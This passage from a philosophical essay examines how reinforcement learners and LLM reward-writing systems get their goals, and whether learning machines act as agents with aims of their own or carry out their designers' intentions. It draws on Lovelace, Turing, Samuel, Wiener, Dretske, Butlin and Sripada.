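If the network can only guess, the reward is 0. If it gives the true number a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. To earn this, the learner has to behave in a recognisably different way for each number, without being told how. However, a robot could earn just as much by holding ten different postures as by learning ten ways to walk. A designer who wants movement can limit the network's input to the robot's position on the floor.

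Even with that fix, the designer still has to choose what the learner predicts, which differences count and whether surprise is good or bad. In another of Sorg's worlds, the agent had to cross between two corners where worms appeared, and its location sensor could not distinguish the two halves of a dark room in the middle. The best reward he found gave a weight of 0.267 to eating and −0.963 to being in places where the agent's predictions were systematically wrong. The agent with this reward avoided the room and ate 895 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 138 for an agent rewarded only for eating. A curious agent, for which the second weight would be positive, would have had a reason to stay in the room.

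### Learning a reward from the task

Researchers have applied meta-learning, or learning how to learn, to rewards. In Zheng and colleagues' 2018 method, the learner first updates its policy using a reward that is partly learned. It then calculates how a small change to the learned part would have affected the updated policy's score on the original task, and adjusts that part to raise the score. Devidze points out that this fails when the task almost never gives a reward, because every version of the policy then scores 0 and the learner can't tell which way to adjust.

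His own method, ExploRS, lets the agent "self-design" its reward, which has three parts:

reward = task reward + learned reward + λ/√N

N grows with the number of visits to a state, so the last part is a bonus for unfamiliar states. With λ = 1, the bonus is 0.5 when N is 4 and 0.1 when N is 100. In the simplest form of the method, the learned reward for an action rises if the action did better than average on the task and falls if it did worse.

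Devidze analysed simplified versions of these rewards on a chain of states, where the only task reward lies at the right-hand end. His formulas give the following for a goal 20 steps to the right of the start and a dead end 40 steps to the left:

| Reward | Steps needed to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| task only | at least 524,288 on average |
| task and learned reward | at least 524,288 on average |
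| task and bonus | 1,240 |
| all three | at most 62 |

The learned reward doesn't help until something leads the agent to the goal, but it then saves most of the remaining work. In experiments on a chain of the same size, averaged over 20 runs, the full method outperformed the alternatives with both learning algorithms he tried. When he added a reward of 0.01 near the wrong end, methods without the bonus could end up collecting that instead of the reward of 1 at the goal.

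As Devidze says, the agent designs its reward without an expert's help. But it judges each design by the task reward it receives as input. Devidze also chose the form of the bonus and the rule for which states count as similar.

### Language models that write reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, took their definition of the problem from Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the candidate rewards. GPT-4 received a short description of a task and the simulator's code, with any existing reward removed, and wrote 16 reward functions. A standard learning method trained a policy on each one. GPT-4 then received the best of the 16 and a summary of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Each run had five rounds, and five separate runs produced 400 candidates per task.

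Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of simulated robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Each task came with a fitness function, such as a check on whether a pair of robot hands had succeeded. Eureka used this function to choose the best of hundreds of candidate rewards. The same function was then used to compare the winners with the human rewards, which gave Eureka an advantage. But the learning method's settings favoured the human rewards, because researchers had tuned them to make those rewards work.

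Later systems mainly improve the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate reward functions in a tree and asks the language model for one with "a higher task score". *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model three roles: one proposes unusual rewards, one makes cautious repairs, and one combines parts of two good rewards. It also keeps the five best rewards found so far, whereas Eureka builds only on the latest round, so its rewards can get worse from one round to the next.

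Chang and colleagues compared the systems on six robot tasks, using the same language model, Qwen3-Max, for all of them. On their scale, a reward given only for completing the task scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1.

| System | Average on six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The right-hand column is recalculated from their results for each task. Most of the apparent advantage over human designers came from one task, opening a cabinet, where the human reward scored 0.12 on the task's own measure and R2E's scored 1.00. R2E still came first on all six tasks and had the highest average success rate on eight further tasks for two-handed robots. As in Eureka, the rewards were selected using the benchmark's own measure of performance or success.

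How much people supply besides the score varies between systems. *EvoNav* (2026), which writes rewards for robot navigation, starts from a task description, metrics, constraints and a simple reward that includes a bonus for success and a penalty for collisions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) requires less from people because it searches for the learner's observations as well as its reward, whereas systems like Eureka keep the observations fixed.

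Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, also had the language model write the score. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a description of the robot and an objective such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible". The model chooses what to measure, writes programs to measure it, and uses them to rank the candidate rewards. The system repeats this process three times and selects the best reward by a vote across the three runs.

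Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks. LEARN-Opt's best reward matched or beat Eureka's best on most tasks, and was clearly better on the cabinet-opening task. The average run of either system did worse than the original human reward on every task, so a user has to run the system several times and pick a good result. Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten runs using metrics they had written themselves, such as average forward speed. A user without such a metric would have to trust the model's judges for this choice too, and the comparison doesn't show how well those judges would choose.

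### Agents that choose their own goals

All these systems search for a better reward for a task that people have set. Goal-setting agents, which some researchers call autotelic, also decide which task to attempt. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes them as agents that generate, select and practise their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes them as agents that find it rewarding to approach goals they have proposed themselves.

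Suppose a robot arm can set itself the goal of moving a ball to any spot on a table. It keeps a record of its success rate in each area and practises where that rate is changing fastest. Near the arm, it has gone from 98% to 99%. At the far edge, which it can't reach, it has stayed at 0%. In the middle, it has gone from 30% to 50%, so the robot chooses a spot there and rewards itself for getting the ball close to it. Once it has mastered the middle, it moves on. (The numbers are invented.)

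This is the best case for saying that a learner sets its own goals. The robot chooses each goal based on what it has learned so far, so the designer may be unable to predict it. The robot also computes its reward from that goal, so the same movement can be good for one goal and bad for another. But the designer decided that distance measures success, that improvement makes a goal worth choosing and that every goal is a position of a ball, so the robot cannot choose any other kind of goal.

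Language models loosen the first of these restrictions, because they can propose any goal they can put into words. Designers usually still filter the proposals, using a model's judgment of what is interesting or a program that checks the results. Some researchers have removed even the request to propose goals. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gave language-model agents a memory and a way to contact an operator, but no task. The agents settled into one of three patterns: building projects, investigating their own methods or developing philosophical ideas. *Is this machine playing?* places agents in a world that did not exist when the models were trained, to observe whether they set tasks, create things or play without being asked.

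Such an agent has no reward function guiding it while it runs, so in this respect it is more independent than the robot arm. However, its tendencies come from pretraining and later reinforcement learning. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, the patterns were consistent across repeated runs and differed between model families, as one would expect if training had produced them.

### Where the regress ends

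In each case there is a measure, or a rule that does the same job, that the system did not learn:

| System | What it worked out | What it was given |
|---|---|---|
| Sorg's forager | the numbers in its reward | a count of worms |
| a curious learner | where it can find surprise or progress | the definition of surprise or progress |
| ExploRS | an additional reward | the task reward |
| Eureka, RF-Agent and R2E | reward code | the benchmark's score |
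| LEARN-Opt | reward code and a score | a sentence stating the objective |
| a goal-setting robot | its current goal | the kinds of goal, the test of success and the rule for choosing |
| a language model without a task | a project or a question | the objectives used in its training |

Having a second model write LEARN-Opt's objective would only move the problem up a level, because something would still have to determine which objectives were worth writing. Alexander reaches the same point in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, where he asks whether reward could teach an agent to design other agents. An agent rewarded for every design will produce many simple ones. To encourage good designs, the reward has to depend on a measure of how good an agent is, and Alexander's proposal takes that measure as an input. No program can exactly compute the best-known candidate, the Legg-Hutter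 measure of universal intelligence.

A system could avoid an endless stack of layers by using its highest measure to judge possible replacements for that measure. Suppose the forager could replace its count of worms with any other measure, and did so whenever the change would lead to more worms. It might end up with a very different measure, as the fish example suggests, but it would have used the original count to select the first replacement. If a copying error changed the measure instead, the new one would not have been selected by any standard, and it is hard to see why an accident would make the aim more the system's own. Either way, a system with a beginning starts from something it did not choose.

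The starting point doesn't have to be a measure that somebody wrote, though. Singh and colleagues originally presented the optimal reward problem with evolution as the designer. On this view, hunger and fear are rewards that helped animals with limited abilities to survive and reproduce. Sorg cites an explanation that people fear even snakes they know to be harmless because they are bad at telling snakes apart and learning from a mistake can be fatal.

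Alexander objects to describing evolution as giving out rewards. He doubts that fitness is a single number, since it is unclear whether 20 weak offspring count for more than three strong ones, or how to score a mutation that increases fertility for generations until a heat wave kills every descendant. If he is right, the regress can end in a selection process that has no measure to maximize. People's motives would then also have started from something they did not choose, so an unchosen starting point does not by itself distinguish a machine from a person. The forager differs from a person because someone designed its starting point and could have decided to count something other than worms.

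## Does a learning machine only carry out its programmer's instructions?

One could argue that if a person designed everything a system started from, whatever the system does later is that person's doing, even when the system learned it. This argument is older than machine learning. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. To prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

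Lovelace accepted that the operator might not know the results in advance. In the same notes she worked out how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones. Twenty-five punched cards specifying the operations would be enough, however far the engine went. Whoever prepared the cards wouldn't need to know the hundredth number, but would need a method for calculating it. Learning machines make this part of her claim harder to defend, because their programmers may not know any good method for the task, only a method for looking for one.

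### Turing's reply

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in his essay on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she had evidence about, and that her description does not rule out a machine that learns. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that learns.

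Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, mainly because he had calculated carelessly or not at all. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

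His remarks on teaching are more relevant to reinforcement learning. Instead of programming an adult mind, Turing proposed programming a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas someone who programs an ordinary calculation tries to keep track of the machine's state at every moment. He found it strange, given this, to insist that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. (The "only" is Turing's. Lovelace's sentence doesn't contain it, though her remark about originating nothing implies it.)

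The idea of a learning machine seems paradoxical because a machine's rules of operation are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, yet learning appears to change them. Turing replied that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Q-learning works this way, since the programmer writes only the update formula, which stays fixed while the estimates change.

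Turing also noticed that a teacher can communicate little through rewards and punishments alone, because the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing concluded that the teacher needs other channels, such as a language for giving orders.

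The same limit matters to the question of who is responsible for what a machine learns. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information, so 500 of them carry at most 500 bits, about as much as 60 characters of ordinary computer text. If describing what a robot has learned takes far more bits than that, the rest must have come from its initial program, its other observations or chance. When the reward comes from a sensor, as in the crawling robot, even the reward bits carry information about the floor, which the programmer may never have seen.

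### The program that beat its author

The dispute became more concrete once a program could beat its programmer. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Arthur Samuel of IBM (1959) reported that a computer had learned to play better checkers than its programmer after 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. He had given it the rules, a "sense of direction", and an incomplete and partly redundant list of features of a position that might matter. He did not tell the program how much each feature mattered, or even whether the feature was good or bad.

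The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach by adding up their features, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose one move wins a piece but leaves the player with three fewer moves to choose from, while another changes neither. With a weight of 4 for a piece and 1 for each available move, the first is worth 4 − 3 = 1 and the second 0, so the program takes the piece. If learning raises the second weight to 2, the first move is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and the program leaves the piece alone. (These numbers are invented.)

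To find good weights, the program played against a copy of itself. One copy adjusted its weights after each move while the other kept its own fixed. If the adjusting copy won, the other adopted its weights. If the adjusting copy did badly, the program changed that copy's weights arbitrarily and tried again. To give the program a sense of direction, Samuel made a position's score count for slightly less the further ahead it lay, so that the program would choose quick wins and slow losses. A discount factor has much the same effect. Good amateurs called the version that learned its weights "tricky but beatable".

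In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener used programs like this as evidence against the popular view that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". People who had played against the checkers programs found them original, both in their unforeseen tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. By his figures, the programs could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, so he concluded that the programmer no longer had fully effective control of them.

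Wiener was mainly worried about speed. He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has acted. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games whose scoring doesn't match what a country wants might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". People therefore need to be sure that the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they desire. This is a clear early description of what researchers now call reward hacking, and in it people still supply the machine's purpose.

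Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "does not possess a will". He argues that the intentions it seems to have are those the programmer specified, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". Anyone who thinks otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

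In comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, from 1952, Samuel (1981) predicted that computers would take over many tasks then done only by people, so he was not underrating them. He wrote that people who followed the paper's point of view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". But he agreed with the paper that the danger lay in human stupidity and not in any independent will of the machine, and he thought Wiener had later become obsessed with the dangers of automation.

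### Surprise, control and authorship

Much of the disagreement between Wiener and Samuel goes away if control and authorship are treated as separate questions. In Wiener's example of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy orders a broom to carry water, doesn't know how to stop it, and nearly drowns. The broom is out of his control because it does exactly what he ordered. So a machine can escape its maker's control, as Wiener feared, even if it has no purpose of its own, as Samuel insisted.

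Whether a behaviour surprises people doesn't show whether it is the programmer's or the machine's own. Nobody who saw only the replies of Turing's program for the Manchester computer could predict them, yet its instructions determined every reply. Parents can often predict which cake a child will pick, but the child still makes the choice. Whether people foresee a behaviour also depends partly on how much they calculate beforehand. A faster computer might let a programmer predict a behaviour that would otherwise have been a surprise, but it wouldn't change whether that behaviour was the machine's own.

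Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" fits some learned behaviour well. The crawling robot isn't rewarded for lifting its hand off the floor itself, but it learns to do so because that helps it move forward. Lifting can therefore count as a subsidiary aim derived from the main one. But the programmer fixed only the aim and the learning method. How the robot moved also depended on the floor, and Tokic's robot learned different gaits on different surfaces under the same reward.

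When Samuel's checkers program played against itself, everything it learned followed from the program, the rules of checkers and whatever arbitrary changes the program made. Somebody with enough patience could have worked out the final weights on paper. Nobody could work out a real robot's gait from its program alone, because the program contains no facts about the carpet or the wet desk. So if everything the robot learns must come from somewhere, some of it must come from the desk rather than the programmer.

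The word "intentions" is more of a problem. The bicycle rode in circles because of the reward Randløv and Alstrøm specified and the learning method they chose. By Samuel's rule, circling was therefore a subsidiary intention of theirs, although they never intended it. Samuel wrote as if specifying something in advance were the same as intending its consequences. In checkers the two are hard to tell apart, since a win is easy to specify and is also what the programmer wants. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin fit his description even less well, because the designers did not intend that behaviour and the reward did not favour it.

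Samuel also leaves out some possibilities when he offers a choice between magic and an illusory human will. Without any magic, a machine could follow its program throughout and still end up with aims that its programmer neither had nor specified. People's actions might have mechanical causes and still be their own. Neither side of the exchange explains when a system's behaviour is explained by what it has learned, even though somebody built it.

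### A robot learns to turn from an edge

The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed such an account while working on a problem about how people's reasons explain their behaviour. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, introduces the problem with the example of raising his arm to turn on his computer. If events in his nervous system fully explain why the arm moved, it is unclear what is left for his reasons to explain.

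Dretske answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is the event that sets off an effect, and a structuring cause is whatever makes that event have that effect. His example in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. He argues that electrical and chemical events trigger an animal's behaviour, but the way the animal represents the world can be a structuring cause.

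For Dretske, learning is what gives a representation this role. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states his conditions for an output to count as an action:

- an internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its surroundings
- the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state
- it learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature

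A bird can learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. If the bird pecks at the pellet and likes it, that state comes to cause pecking, because the state was correlated with red pellets.

In an invented example, a wheeled robot on a pale table can drive forward or turn. Its light sensor points at the surface just ahead and reads bright over the table and dark past the edge. Driving on the table gives a reward of 1, turning gives 0, and falling off gives −10 and ends the attempt. The robot uses Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and its estimates start at 0. After it has driven around for a while, its estimate for driving forward when the reading is bright has risen to 2.

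The sensor then reads dark for the first time. Both actions have an estimate of 0, and the robot happens to drive forward. It falls, and the estimate for driving forward in the dark state drops to 0.5 × (−10) = −5. The next time the sensor reads dark, turning has the higher estimate, so the robot turns, which brings the table back into view. The estimate for turning becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.9. From then on, a dark reading makes the robot turn.

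The dark reading triggers each turn through a processor that compares two numbers. Those numbers favour turning because dark readings coincided with edges and driving on led to a fall, and this history is the structuring cause. All three of Dretske's conditions hold. On his account, the sensor state has acquired the function of indicating an edge, and it causes turning because of what it indicates.

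A robot whose programmer wrote the rule "if dark, turn" behaves the same way on this table as the learning robot, and the same event triggers each turn. But the structuring cause is the programmer's knowledge that dark means an edge, so Samuel's description is right for this robot. The two robots behave differently on a black table above a white floor. The programmed robot gets a dark reading at once and turns on the spot indefinitely. A learning robot that starts afresh learns to drive when the reading is dark and to turn when it is bright, although nobody has changed its program. Its programmer decided that falling was bad, but didn't need to know which reading went with an edge.

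The third condition excludes luck. If the robot got its rewards at random and happened to end up turning at dark readings, the connection between darkness and edges would have played no part in its learning. The turns would keep it safe, but on Dretske's account they wouldn't be actions.

A strip of black tape in the middle of the table is a harder case. The robot turns there too, but it is unclear whether it has mistaken the tape for an edge. Darkness and edges always coincided in its training, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun, so perhaps the state only indicates darkness, and the robot made no mistake. A defender of Dretske can answer that falls formed the connection, and only edges lead to falls. This answer is reasonable for the robot, but it may be much harder to find out what each internal state has come to indicate in a system with millions of them.

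Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning has to set up the connection, when evolution or design could do so. One answer is that otherwise thermostats would qualify as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself. He suggests also requiring an agent to be autonomous in the sense used in a standard AI textbook, which means being to some degree independent of what its designers knew. On the black table, the learning robot meets this requirement and the programmed one doesn't.

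Dretske did not think this made artificial intelligence possible. Butlin notes that Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine intelligence requires learning, and that nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. That conclusion is strange for the robot on the table, since people made its body and its learning method but not the link between darkness and turning. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) makes the related reply that a system can acquire a new state that represents something, but a state it already has can also begin to represent something. Engineers could therefore install states in advance that are "destined" to acquire a particular meaning once the machine is at work.

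### Why rewards and not labels

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was trained by supervised learning. For each training image, AlexNet gave a probability to each of 1,000 categories, and a learning method then used the correct label to adjust it. Some internal pattern came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it only labels pictures and doesn't seem to pursue anything.

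Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, DeepMind's program for Atari games. AlexNet's feedback specified the correct output, whereas DQN received only the change in the game's score. DQN's joystick moves also affected the next screen, while AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. A move that scored nothing might be necessary for a high score later, so DQN had to learn what its moves made possible.

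He therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value if it contributes to later success, for example by leading to a state where the system can get more reward. The robot on the table qualifies as an agent. Turning earns a reward of 0, so the robot's estimate of 0.9 for turning came entirely from the next state, in which it could drive on.

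Suppose instead that somebody labelled thousands of sensor readings "drive" or "turn", and a network learned to reproduce the labels. The robot could behave exactly like the one that learned from falls. Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its training did not depend on what happened when it turned. The person who chose the labels took that into account.

His test gives these verdicts on other systems:

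| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| one that averages the total reward that followed each action | yes | the averages reflect where each action led |
| a reinforcement learner that engineers have stopped from learning further | yes | its outputs still result from the earlier learning |
| one that learns which of several slot machines pays best | generally no | its choices don't change the situation it faces |
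| a planner that works from a finished model of its environment | no | it has learned nothing |
| a language model trained only to predict the next word | no | its outputs in training don't affect its later inputs |

Because the test depends on a system's history, two systems that behave identically can get different verdicts. Philosophers have long discussed a "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. Many people will find this hard to believe, because the replica would step back from cliffs and argue about philosophy as a person does. Butlin replies that a test based only on how a system currently produces its outputs has trouble separating AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

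The case is less clear for language models that receive further training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote its solutions piece by piece, each piece became part of its next input, and the reward came at the end. Described this way, its training appears to meet Butlin's test. But one could also treat each complete solution as a single output that earns a single reward, which makes the task more like choosing between slot machines. Richens, Rowland and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, argue that agency always depends on a frame of reference in this way, so one can't measure it without first choosing a frame. One reason to prefer the first description here is that the training adjusted the probability of each piece, not only of whole solutions.

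### Acting for a reason

Some learners also predict what their actions will lead to. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) proposes that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

If the robot on the table has such a model, the model records that driving on when the reading is dark leads to a fall, and that turning leads back to a bright reading. Before each move, the robot calculates two steps ahead. Driving on comes to −10, while turning and then driving comes to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it turns. The robot with only a table of estimates turns because turning has led to higher reward in the past, whereas the planning robot turns because it predicts that it would otherwise fall. The planning robot's reason is much closer to what we mean by a person's reason for turning back.

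The two robots also respond differently to change. Suppose somebody attaches a dark ramp to the edge, so that driving on is now safe and earns 1. If the planning robot updates its model after one successful trip, its estimate for driving on becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and it drives on from then on. The other robot's estimate for driving on starts at −5. With the earlier numbers, three successful trips raise it to −1.1, then 0.85, then about 1.8, and only the third takes it above the 0.9 for turning. The robot would have to make those trips as experiments, because turning looks better until then.

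*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), published later in the same journal, *Mind & Language*, defines agency more strictly. It holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. By that definition, the planning robot is an agent and the robot with only a table of estimates is not.

Samuel's checkers program was arguably an agent under either definition. It looked ahead by considering different moves, and it scored the resulting positions with weights it had learned from play. Samuel supplied the rules for looking ahead, as DeepMind later did for AlphaZero, but not the weights. If the program was an agent, Samuel was wrong to conclude, merely because it followed his rules, that it had no intentions of its own.

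### The designer chose what counts as success

One could accept all this and still object that the robot turns from the edge only because its designer set the reward for a fall at −10. If the designer had typed +10, the same robot would have learned to go over the edge. On this view, the robot may be an agent in some limited sense, but it is still carrying out somebody else's decision about what matters.

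An older version of this objection is that computers never decide anything; only the people who use them do. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that this confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. American voters give one person the power to make presidential decisions, and in that sense they use the president to decide, but the president still decides. Moor considered Samuel's program a very clear case of decision making, because it worked out which moves were available, evaluated them and selected one. He did not think decision making had to be conscious, since people make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

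Moor's comparison shows that a decision doesn't belong to whoever assigned the job. It is less convincing about aims, because a president brings aims to the office and can disappoint the voters by pursuing them, whereas Samuel's program could not choose to lose instead of trying to win.

Butlin's account contains a reply to the objection about designers, though he does not develop it at length. He points out that every real form of learning comes from natural selection or design. Natural selection determined which pellets the bird would find rewarding, but the bird is still the one that acts when it pecks. If having a standard of success set from outside disqualified a learner from being an agent, no animal would be one. Butlin even thinks the origin of learning counts in favour of attributing goals, because a learning process that evolved or was designed has a function of its own, which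 gives more reason to judge its results by a standard.

The objector can say that a designer has intentions and natural selection doesn't, so the designer's intentions are a rival explanation for a machine's behaviour. They are the better explanation for the robot with the rule "if dark, turn". For the learning robot, the designer's intentions explain why falling is bad and why the robot learns. But only its history on that table explains why it turns at dark readings and not at bright ones.

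This reply shows that a system can be an agent while pursuing a goal somebody else set, as people with jobs often do. It doesn't show that the system chose the goal, and Butlin doesn't claim it does. He defines the minimum that separates agents from everything else, and leaves out most of what is special about human agency, such as reflecting on one's own motives.

Butlin's account also makes it harder to say what a learner's goal is. He derives goals from the history of learning, so on his account the CoinRun agent's goal is to get more reward, and it fails when it runs past the coin. Judged by where it heads in new levels, its goal is to reach the right-hand end, and it succeeds. Butlin says he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind, so he could accept both descriptions. But each partly supports Samuel's side. If the goal is reward, the agent's standard of success is the one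 its designers wrote. If the goal is the right-hand end, it isn't the designers' goal, but the agent has it only because they happened to put every coin there.

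## Can an agent be autonomous if it cannot change its reward?

Reinforcement learners count as agents on Butlin's account, but a system can be an agent without deserving praise or blame for what it does. In a May 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada argues that no reinforcement learner truly deserves either. He calls an agent morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it.

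Sripada's conclusion may also apply to people if their brains learn by reinforcement, an idea he takes seriously but considers an open empirical question. *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) describes the main evidence for it. In the 1990s, researchers found that the activity of dopamine neurons closely matches the error in a standard reinforcement learning method, which is the gap between the reward an animal expected and what it now expects or gets.

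### Sripada's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A designer or biology supplies the reward function in advance.
2. An agent that acts knowingly and competently can choose only what its reward function favours.
3. Learning cannot revise the reward function, because the reward function is the standard for what counts as learning.
4. So an agent with a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does.

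The first premise looks false for people, since nobody is born a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. Sripada replies that people are born with a basis for forming attachments. A child may be born to enjoy athletic displays and the company of a parent and friends. If they watch the Lions together, the child becomes attached to the team, and its wins become rewarding. The same child might have supported another team if they had grown up in another city.

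For the second premise, Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes, say 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. If the agent's estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it takes the cheese. It may get grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese. Likewise, an agent whose reward function favours a bad outcome over a good one will choose the bad one if its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes.

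The third premise fits the learning methods described earlier. The Q-learning update uses the reward but never changes it. An agent that finds grapes where it expected cheese can correct its estimate of that path, but it can't learn that cheese is worth less than 10, because every update counts cheese as 10.

Philosophers already had general arguments against moral responsibility. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument assumes determinism, the view that the distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Nobody controls the past or the laws, so nobody is responsible for what follows from them. Sripada's argument doesn't assume determinism, because an agent would still have a reward function it didn't choose even if many events happened by chance.

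Galen Strawson's basic argument doesn't need determinism either. He holds that to be responsible for acting on a desire, you must be responsible for having that desire. This leads to a regress, because you would have had to choose the desire on the basis of some earlier desire, and so on. Sripada avoids the regress by taking one part of the agent as given and asking what the agent can then do.

Sripada probably doesn't avoid Strawson's principle altogether. Someone could accept all three premises and still ask why an agent that can't change its reward function isn't responsible for its actions. The natural answer is that the agent isn't responsible for having that reward function, which is Strawson's principle. Sripada instead relies on the intuition that such an agent isn't responsible, and he can fairly say that his example makes it clearer what the intuition is about.

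### Five attempts to escape

One of the five replies Sripada considers is that his example is too simple, because a real agent plans, deliberates and controls its impulses in an enormous range of situations. He answers that a larger world doesn't remove the constraint, since an agent with many ways to get cheese still can't knowingly and competently prefer grapes.

Adding randomness doesn't make the agent more autonomous. If it does what it has learned nine times out of ten and chooses grapes otherwise, it only becomes less predictable.

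A third reply is to let the agent learn its reward function. As with the systems that write their own rewards, something must then determine which reward functions are better. Sripada calls this a higher-order reward function, and it is fixed in advance, as the original was.

In the fourth reply, the agent is rewarded for doing whatever morality requires and has to work out what that is. It might start with the principle that it may deceive others for its own benefit, ask whether it could rationally want everyone to follow that principle, and conclude that it couldn't. It would then give up such deception, although nobody had told it to.

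Sripada answers that another agent might start with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and that neither agent chose its starting reward. The second agent could follow the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion about deception, but the conclusion would not motivate it.

The last reply is that a bad starting reward may not matter for an agent's aims, just as a bad starting belief may not matter for a Bayesian learner, who updates probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose a bag contains either 80% red balls or 20% red balls. Ann thinks the chance that it is mostly red is 1%, and Ben thinks it is 99%. They draw ten balls, putting each one back, and eight are red. This result is 4,096 times as likely if the bag is mostly red, so Ann's probability rises to about 98% and Ben's to over 99.99%.

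Sripada thinks this comparison matches up the wrong parts. Beliefs change through learning, so they correspond to a reinforcement learner's value estimates. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy that makes one belief better than another. One such standard is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, with lower scores being better. If it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who always says 70% has an average score of 0.21, and one who always says 0% has an average of 0.70. A learner that aimed for the highest score would settle on 0%, and seeing more days of weather would not correct that aim.

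This answer weakens the analogy and shows that the argument depends heavily on the assumption that a single fixed standard governs everything the agent does.

### Is the reward what the agent is after?

The day before Sripada's talk, at the same symposium, de Font-Reaulx (2026) questioned in *Evidentialism about Reward* whether reward is such a standard. In textbook reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal that updates the learner's estimates and the thing the learner tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx thinks that in people these are two different things.

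People regard habits like compulsive scrolling as a problem and can resist them when they think about it, which suggests that they don't ultimately want only the brain signals that food, sex and avoiding harm set off. If they did, love and science would be just means to those signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them.

On another view, reward comes from achieving goals that people acquire during their lives, such as Haas's examples of getting married and going to graduate school. This view would undermine Sripada's first premise, since biology supplies no goal of going to graduate school. De Font-Reaulx objects that people seem to acquire final goals by learning, and they can't learn without already having something to aim at.

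His own proposal is that reward signals are evidence of what he calls basic value, just as signals from the eye are evidence of how far away an object is. The mind uses reward signals to estimate how valuable something is. Someone who knows that a button produces the signal artificially can disregard it, as we disregard an optical illusion once we know how it works.

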